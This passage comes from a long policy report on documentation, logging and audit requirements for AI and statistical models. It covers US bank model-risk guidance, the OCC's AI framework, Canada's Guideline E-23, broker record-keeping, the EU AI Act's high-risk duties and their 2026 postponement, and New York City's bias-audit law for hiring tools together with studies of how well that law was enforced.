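In 2011 the regulators wrote that without adequate documentation, model risk management "will be ineffective". They named supervisors among the people who benefit from it, and told banks to obtain documents from their suppliers and have validators describe what they had reviewed. The 2026 passage on documentation is shorter, at two sentences, and mentions continuity of operations, keeping track of recommendations and exceptions, and help with fixing models. These are all uses inside the bank, and the passage no longer mentions readers who are new to the model.

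Some expectations remain elsewhere in the text. For example, validators still assess and document a model's design, and critics still need expertise, independence and standing. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count as a model because it used statistical theory, although the new definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. The exception for urgent business needs is more worrying in light of that case, because an office that has exceeded its risk limit will regard its need for a model with a lower reading as urgent.

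Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from SR 26-2. According to a footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds incomplete documentation therefore has to explain why the gaps are dangerous, not just point them out. This could improve examinations by directing attention to the model itself, but examiners often need the missing documentation to find out whether the model is dangerous.

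The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning, such as a program that estimates the risk of default, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine the controls for those systems through their own risk management. In the mortgage case, the guidance would cover the model that scores the application but not the chatbot that recommended the mortgage.

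The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It said the agencies would "in the near future" ask for public comment on model risk management and banks' use of AI. Five months later, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside the federal guidance on model risk.

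### What examiners ask for anyway

Despite the exclusion, federal examiners were asking banks about AI two months after the new guidance came out, according to anonymous sources cited by Reuters. State and federal documents published since then show what examiners might ask.

Pape reported that the playbook state regulators published in September includes risk tiers, which let examiners spend more time on the uses that could do the most harm. By November, the states were making AI part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

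Examiners may not accept a bank's word that it has no AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) says such a bank could have to produce its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and records of recent changes to its platforms. A supplier may have added an AI feature in a routine update, or employees may be using a chatbot that nobody approved. Requesting these records is a sensible way to check whether the AI inventory is complete, because the examiner can compare documents that different people wrote for different purposes. If the AI inventory is empty but the vendor list includes a customer-service product that gained a chatbot in June, the bank has a discrepancy to explain. Neither document will show that an employee pasted customer data into a chatbot on a personal phone.

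The OCC's framework of 4 November, Bulletin 2026-54, is the most detailed federal document on the subject. Its term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order and covers the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes ordinary mortgage chatbots, although AI researchers normally reserve it for systems far more capable than people.

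The OCC divides the framework into sixteen components. "Documentation & Auditability", number 2.14, takes up less than a page and belongs to the "Assurance" group, together with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. This placement makes sense because an auditor can start from a test result and the matching approval, although documents alone can't establish that a control works.

Other components also involve documentation. In Morrison Foerster's summary, before launch and again after any material change, a bank may document a system's intended and excluded uses, who can use it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. An examiner could compare this document with the mortgage chatbot's event log. If the stated purpose is to explain mortgage products but the log contains recommendations to individual customers, the chatbot is doing something nobody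 approved.

The framework also distinguishes between two kinds of human oversight, which leave different evidence. A loan officer who approves each recommendation before the customer sees it is "in the loop", and the bank can keep a record of every approval. A manager who watches the chatbot's performance and can intervene is "on the loop". Unless the software records what the manager saw and did, an examiner can't tell whether the manager was paying attention. Even a complete record of approvals is limited evidence of careful review, because an officer who approves 400 recommendations in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each.

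The framework isn't binding, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it even to assess themselves. Banks tend to follow such guidance anyway, so it works as an informal standard. A bank can't be sure its documentation is sufficient until an examiner has reviewed it.

The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI. According to a footnote, a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The footnote doesn't identify the person or the AI system, as a complete audit trail entry would.

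### The argument over lighter guidance

Banks had reasons to want less detail. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's compliance blog, examiners had turned SR 11-7 into a checklist and issued formal findings for gaps such as missing paperwork on independent validation or too little testing against rival models. The vendor offers no figures, but the complaint is plausible, because a bank that has to document 800 models to the same standard has less time for the 20 that could do serious damage.

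The OCC had already tried to correct one such reading in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model annually. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but that review could simply confirm that the earlier validation was still good. A cautious bank or examiner could easily have read this as requiring a full validation every year.

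Generative AI makes a fixed procedure even harder to apply. If a supplier updates its model every month, an annual validation will usually describe a version that customers no longer use. Detailed rules written for the chatbots of 2026 might be useless for the agents of 2028. The agencies said they left these systems out because the technology is changing so quickly.

But removing guidance doesn't necessarily help banks. In a submission on AI regulation, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), whose members include the largest US bank holding companies, raised concerns about barriers created by "a lack of regulatory clarity". A bank deciding how to validate a chatbot now has federal guidance that excludes chatbots, a federal framework that sets no expectations, and possibly a state examiner with a list of documents to request.

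*American Banker*'s "Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction" argues that banks still have to deal with the dangers of generative AI without guidance, and that criminals are adopting it faster than traditional controls can adapt. Another *American Banker* opinion piece asks whether a bank has an auditable inventory of every AI tool its staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts, and who is accountable if an agent's decisions put some groups at a disadvantage. SR 26-2 does not require banks to be able to answer either question.

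The critics disagree about the remedy. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. State attorneys general have instead gone to Congress, which they want to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

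The London Whale case gives some support to both sides. JPMorgan had a review group, a written review and a formal approval while the stricter guidance was in force, and it still lost more than $6 billion. More paperwork of the same kind would hardly have helped. But investigators could see that the reviewers had known about the spreadsheets, because the reviewers had written it down. The investigators could not date the formula error, because nobody had logged the change. The regulators could have cut the routine paperwork for minor models and, for important ones, kept the requirements for documentation that an outsider can follow and a log of every change. These requirements take relatively little work to meet, and they are the parts of SR 11-7 that would be most useful for a chatbot whose instructions change every week.

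### Canada's broader rule

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, covers AI in its general guidance on models, Guideline E-23. It published the final version in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, without the $30 billion threshold that the US agencies use.

The US guidance and the Canadian guideline differ mainly in how they define a model. The US guidance says a model produces "quantitative estimates", while the Canadian guideline says it processes data to generate results, using techniques that explicitly include AI and machine learning. A chatbot that writes a paragraph of mortgage advice clearly fits the Canadian definition, whereas under the US one it could be disputed whether text counts as a quantitative estimate. Under the Canadian guideline, the bank therefore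 has to include the chatbot in its inventory, give it a risk rating and manage it from the rationale for building it through to its retirement.

E-23 is also a set of principles, and it lets institutions do less for lower-risk models. The Canadian supervisor therefore shared the concern about excessive paperwork but did not exclude new technology from its guidance. The guideline is not yet in force, so it is unknown whether this approach produces safer models. It should at least make gaps easier to identify, because a Canadian examiner can ask why a chatbot is missing from the model inventory without first having to explain, as a US examiner must, why it should be there.

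A Canadian bank with a US subsidiary may keep one set of records that satisfies the stricter supervisor. A second, less detailed system could easily cost more than it saves, and the parent company will want to know about the subsidiary's models in any case.

### Brokers' prompts and answers

US securities brokers have much firmer duties to keep records. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, they must keep communications about their business for at least three years and make them easy to access for the first two. If an AI tool sends a customer a message about an investment, the broker has to treat it like an email from an employee. It is less clear whether the rule covers a question that an employee types into a chatbot and never shows to anyone.

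In its December 2025 report on supervision, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, suggested that firms using generative AI consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model they used and when. This advice is not binding, but a broker that follows it will be able to check what a customer saw if the customer complains.

Since 2023 brokers have also been able to choose between storing electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite and using a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail of changes and deletions. The audit-trail system must be able to recreate the original record, which a plain hash chain like the one in the Brown library could not do.

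## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and technical documentation

US brokers have to keep some AI messages because they have to keep all their business communications. The EU's AI Act, which was written specifically for AI, requires companies to keep technical documentation for ten years and event logs for at least six months. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. For systems such as credit-scoring tools, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and moved the start to December 2027. No company has yet had to give an authority the file that the Act describes, so nobody knows how useful such files will be.

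### Which systems count as high-risk

The duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. EU safety law already regulates products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. If such a product needs a safety check by an outside body, an AI system that is the product or one of its safety components counts as high-risk. Stand-alone systems are also high-risk if they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, policing and access to essential services. Software that evaluates people's creditworthiness is on the list, unless its purpose is to detect fraud.

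The mortgage chatbot is probably not high-risk if it only explains products, but the tool that scores the customer's application is. US guidance also separates the two, but by their technology, while the EU list classifies systems by their purpose. So if the bank let its chatbot estimate whether customers could repay a loan, the chatbot would become high-risk too.

A provider can exempt a system on the Act's high-risk list if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts loan applications by date might qualify. A credit-scoring tool can't, because it uses personal data to evaluate people. This is profiling under the Act, and a listed system that does it is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it has to write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, register the system in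 an EU database and show the reasons to any authority that asks.

### Before the tool goes on sale

Suppose a software company in Lyon has trained a tool that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default within two years, and a bank in Madrid wants to use it. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives their current duties.

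Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management system for as long as the tool exists. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimate how serious they are, reduce them through better design where it can, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the tool goes on sale, the company must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it can't lawfully choose a pass mark to fit the results. But the Act doesn't set the pass mark, and the company itself judges what risk is acceptable.

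The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold. If the company tests the tool on 10,000 past borrowers, the tool might predict 500 defaults, exactly the number that occurred. But it might predict 120 defaults among the 1,000 borrowers under 25, when only 80 occurred, and too few among everyone else. The total would be correct even though the tool overstated young borrowers' risk by half. Article 10 requires the company to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, which should prompt it to test groups separately.

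To test for differences between ethnic groups, the company needs to know borrowers' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. Article 4a allows the company to use such data if there is no other way to run the test. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects the borrowers, but an auditor who arrives three years later can't repeat the test and has to rely on the company's report of it.

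Those reports go into the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the company to finish before the tool goes on sale and keep up to date afterwards. Annex IV lists the minimum contents:

- the tool's purpose, version and instructions for use, and the hardware and software it works with
- how the company built it, including design choices, assumptions and any components from other suppliers
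- where the training data came from and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the test methods, metrics and results, with reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- its limits, its accuracy for particular groups and the human oversight it needs
- the risk management system, later changes, the standards applied and the plan for monitoring after sale

This demanding list is closer to the 2011 US guidance on bank models than to the shorter guidance that replaced it. The signed and dated test reports are especially useful because they identify someone who can answer questions about a result. Small and medium-sized companies may give the same elements in a simplified form that the European Commission will draw up. The Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps".

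Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for work such as design, testing, data management, record-keeping and incident reporting. The system must state which managers and staff are responsible for what. If a bank builds its own scoring tool, its existing governance under EU financial law counts as meeting most of Article 17, but the bank must still satisfy the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The written procedures can show how a company intended to work, but an inspector needs dated records to check whether staff followed them for a particular version of a model.

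### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

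The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that checks faces on camera against a police database. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit-scoring tools, so the company has to work out what to log from the three purposes. A sensible log would include the time, the version of the tool, an application number, the score and whether a loan officer overruled it.

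The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of a model with details of the circumstances, and giving every dataset an identifier and every training run a number, so that a team can trace a bad result back to the data behind it. This is good practice, but it is the institute's interpretation of Article 12. The international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion should eventually make such interpretations more consistent.

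The Act also doesn't settle whether a company has to keep full prompts and outputs. Even for biometric identification, the minimum includes only the inputs that led to a match. For other systems, it depends on whether the log can serve its purposes without the full text. If the scoring tool always gives the same score for the same data, the bank can recompute a disputed score from the applicant's data and the right version of the tool. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary, so the case for keeping full text is stronger, but its conversations may also contain more private information than a loan application. Privacy law applies to whatever the company keeps.

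Article 12 also does not require hashes, signatures or any other protection against later changes to the log, so an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit could satisfy its wording. It covers only events that the system records automatically, so managers' approvals belong in the technical documentation or the quality management files. A company that follows only the Act may therefore have all the facts that the Brown University design calls for, but in three places, and an investigator will have to match them by date.

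### Six months of logs and ten years of documents

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessors | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Event logs under the provider's control | Provider | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, at least 6 months |
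| Event logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, at least 6 months |

Articles 18, 19 and 26 set these periods. Other EU or national law, particularly on privacy, can change the six-month minimum. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, which can mean keeping them longer. Who controls the logs depends mainly on where the tool runs. If the bank runs it on its own servers, the bank has the logs and the company in Lyon may have none.

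Six months is too short a time to keep logs for credit scoring. An applicant who was refused in January and complains in September could find that the bank still has the documents describing the tool but no longer has the log entry for their application. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial guide to the amended text, notes that people can obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. The bank will struggle to provide one without a record of the score.

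Article 72 makes the problem worse because it requires the company to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The obvious check is to compare predicted defaults with actual ones. But the tool predicts defaults over two years, so a company that kept logs for only six months would delete the predictions before most of the results were known. A company that takes Article 72 seriously has to keep the scores for at least two years, and can cite the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" to justify this.

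The company also needs data from the bank, which knows who repaid. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant, but banks meet this duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law. The company would be wise to require repayment data in the contract. Even then, neither the company nor the bank will learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. This makes it much easier to detect that the tool accepts too many bad borrowers than that it turns away good ones, which is the harm that matters most to applicants.

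The bank must also assign competent people to oversee the tool and make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Before first using a credit-scoring tool, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The Omnibus lets it reuse parts of any assessment it has already written under privacy law.

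Breaches of most of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's guide. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small companies and small mid-caps, so one with a turnover of €20 million could pay up to €600,000. The maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company therefore faces a lower maximum fine for handing over a misleading file than for never writing one, although a misleading file could easily be hiding a breach that carries the higher fine.

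### Who checks the file

Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on sale. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and education, the provider does this assessment itself, and no outsider needs to read the material. The company in Lyon confirms that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the tool as the documentation describes.

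Outside assessors, called notified bodies, may be involved with biometric systems and AI in regulated products. Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have fully applied official European standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise a notified body has to examine their quality management and technical documentation. Providers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure in the product's safety law, which for many medical devices involves a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the Act's other seven high-risk areas if self-assessment works badly.

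After assessing its tool, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. The declaration is the company's own attestation that its system meets the requirements, though a buyer could easily mistake it for official approval. It identifies whom an authority can punish if the claim is false, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the company has seen the test results.

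The declaration is more credible if the company expects an inspection. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, and also the logs if the provider controls them. For AI that banks use in their financial services, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which already has examiners and regular contact with the banks. The authority responsible for a company that sells recruitment software may have neither examiners nor regular contact with the company. The Omnibus clarified that bodies responsible for protecting fundamental rights should request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain them from the company if necessary. These bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

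The tool needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the tool's purpose. The provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing changes in advance, for example that it will retrain the tool every quarter on new repayment data within stated limits. It then needs a record of each retraining to show that it stayed within those limits.

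### The 2026 postponement

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk rules were due to start. The main reason was that the European standards were late. These standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements an engineer can test. Without them, the company in Lyon has to decide both what the law means and whether its own tool complies. Some countries had also been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for outside assessment. EU lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly.

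The Commission first proposed that the rules apply only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal briefing. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which gives companies more certainty. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless lawmakers pass another delay.

The negotiations were quick by EU standards. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, held the first round of political talks with Parliament on 26 March (Council of the EU, 2026). Negotiators had hoped to agree by late April but disagreed about the list of regulated products, according to a later briefing on Mondaq. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, dates the political agreement to 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

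The Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, gives these dates for the main high-risk requirements:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some vendors still state on their pages that Article 12 took effect in August 2026, and buyers have reason to be suspicious of any sales pitch that relies on this. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and the Commission is supposed to add similar requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission no longer has to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan under Article 72, but it has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before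 the first companies need it.

Under Article 111, systems on the market before the new date have to meet the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it. If the company in Lyon lawfully sells the first copy of its tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to other banks in 2029 without meeting the requirements. The exemption also covers deployers, so those banks wouldn't have to keep logs under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

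This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them. A credit-scoring tool can't stay the same for long, because borrowers' behaviour changes with the economy, but it is unclear how much a company can retrain it before the design has changed significantly. The Act's introductory text treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification, but the definition of a substantial modification refers to the first conformity assessment, which an exempt tool never had. A company that wants to use the exemption should therefore keep a dated record of its first sale and every later change, which is a large part of an audit trail.

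*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the delay. From August 2026, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Other supporters of lighter rules were less satisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that delaying it fixes neither problem.

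Loan applicants have the opposite complaint, that they must wait another 16 months for the protections and may wait much longer if their bank uses an exempt tool. The missing standards are a good reason to postpone requirements that nobody can yet measure, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, but a weaker reason to postpone all the record-keeping. A company can save its logs for six months and have someone sign its test reports without waiting for a standard, even if it later has to change the format. Lawmakers could have kept the old date for those two duties, which would have given authorities some files to learn from before the rest of the rules began.

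### Suppliers outside the EU

The software company would have the same duties if it were in Toronto instead of Lyon. The Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, and to providers and deployers abroad if people use the system's output in the EU. The Toronto company would have to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation and the declaration available to authorities for ten years. If the company appears to be breaking the Act, the representative has to end the arrangement and tell the authorities. An importer has to check that the documentation exists and that the company has carried out its conformity assessment.

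Many suppliers never sell a high-risk system themselves. A US company might provide the language model that reads applicants' bank statements for the scoring tool. Article 25 requires the tool's provider and such a supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The agreement could require the supplier to announce new model versions, share test results and known weaknesses, and keep its own logs for as long as the provider does. The rule exempts suppliers that publish components under an open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus made breaches of the rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

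The Madrid bank can also become a provider without intending to, if it puts its own name on the scoring tool, substantially modifies it, or uses a general-purpose assistant to judge creditworthiness. The original seller must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known failures and give access for testing. The seller is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. In that case, the bank would have to write technical documentation for a system whose training data it has never seen, and the maker would have no duty under this rule to help.

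A bank should look for such a sentence before it signs. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 will run for two years after the rules start, and the bank will find it harder to get test results and logs from a supplier it has already paid.

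## New York City's published audits of hiring software

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of recruitment software will assess their own systems and need not publish their test results. In New York City, by contrast, employers have since July 2023 been allowed to use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. This requirement comes from Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, which was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so there is some evidence of how companies behave under such a rule.

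### Tools, audits and notices

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains the term in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a prediction or classification, such as a score for how well an applicant fits a job. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this happens when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

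Suppose an accountancy firm in Manhattan uses software to rank applicants. If the ranking counts for 40% of the decision, and the interview and references for 30% each, the law applies. If the firm keeps the same software but changes the weights to 30% for the ranking and 40% for the interview, the law no longer applies unless staff use the ranking to overrule other evidence.

The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but not searching a database for people to invite to apply. It applies only to jobs done at least part of the time at an office in the city and to remote jobs attached to an office there.

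The auditor cannot work for the employer or the supplier, or have a significant financial interest in either. The auditor also cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A supplier may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer must make sure an audit took place.

The employer then publishes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the results, and how many people the auditor couldn't assign to a group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it also has to tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,500 a day.

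### Working out the impact ratio

The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) tells auditors to calculate each group's selection rate and compare it with the rate of the most selected group. If the tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 120 of 300 in group B, then:

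selection rate of A = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

selection rate of B = 120 ÷ 300 = 40%

impact ratio of A = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Two groups might have the same share above the median even though nearly all of the top 5%, the people the employer interviews, come from one of them.

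US employers usually compare such ratios with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Group A would have needed 64 selections instead of 60 to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 does not require this or any other minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

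The number of applicants also matters. Selecting 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 12 of 30 from the other gives the same ratio of 0.75. If a tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time with these 50 applicants, but only about 3% of the time with the original 500. The city has set no requirement for statistical significance.

Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Pooling gives the auditor more applicants to count, but it can hide a problem at one company, as in this invented example:

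| | Women selected | Men selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer 2 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish the perfect score in the bottom row, even though the tool selects men twice as often as women at the first employer.

Even an accurate ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.0. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be measuring a skill that the job requires, but the employer would need separate evidence of this, such as a comparison of scores with later job performance.

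The ratio also leaves out disability and age. If a tool scores recorded interviews and marks down everyone who stammers, the ratios for sex and race might hardly change, because few applicants stammer and they belong to every group. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but the published audit then doesn't show people in the smallest groups how the tool treats them.

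Auditors are not allowed to use software to infer anyone's race or sex, so the calculation depends on what applicants chose to disclose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could apparently do the required arithmetic from the employer's spreadsheet without ever seeing the tool. While developing compliance software for employers, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) ran into problems with the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

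### 391 employers and 18 audits

The first large check of the law came a few months after enforcement began. Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

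Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of these employers, 267 had jobs open in New York City at the time, and they had published 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emails afterwards. Some documents were hard to find. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study, 26 replied, and this turned up two more audits.

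The study can't establish that the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, as the accountancy firm could by changing its weights. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check that claim, because it depends on how recruiters use the tool inside the company.

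The researchers call this "null compliance". A missing audit is evidence of a breach only if the employer is known to have needed one, so finding 14 audits on employers' websites doesn't show how many employers complied. If 140 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city were using covered tools, one in ten had published the required audit, but if only 14 were using them, all had.

The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But the reports left out another fifth of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups, as the 2% rule allows, and one report gave no ratios for race.

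In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. It didn't reply when the researchers contacted it.

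Employers have a financial reason to hold back poor results. At $1,500 a day, a year without an audit costs at most $547,500 for one violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for such a case and doesn't protect the employer. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad audits, but that explains the figures more plausibly than almost every tool in the city being above the threshold, so the published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

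### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits. Even a working line would have brought in few complaints about the most secretive employers, because their applicants wouldn't have known that a tool was being used.

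DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. The 17 are possible breaches rather than a count of companies found at fault. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

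All 32 companies had published audits, and DCWP had taken their names from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP could therefore find faults in published audits, but not employers that had failed to publish a required audit. To find those employers, it would have to ask companies which tools they use and how much weight recruiters give them.

In its response, DCWP cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence because the agency had barely looked for any. It agreed to carry out 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints, annual checks on audit dates, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained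 about, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about hidden fees, employment agencies and delivery workers' pay, but none about hiring software. By November, DCWP had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advised companies to list their automated employment tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. DCWP is now better equipped to enforce Local Law 144, but a larger staff won't help much if the department still waits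 for complaints.

### Mobley v. Workday

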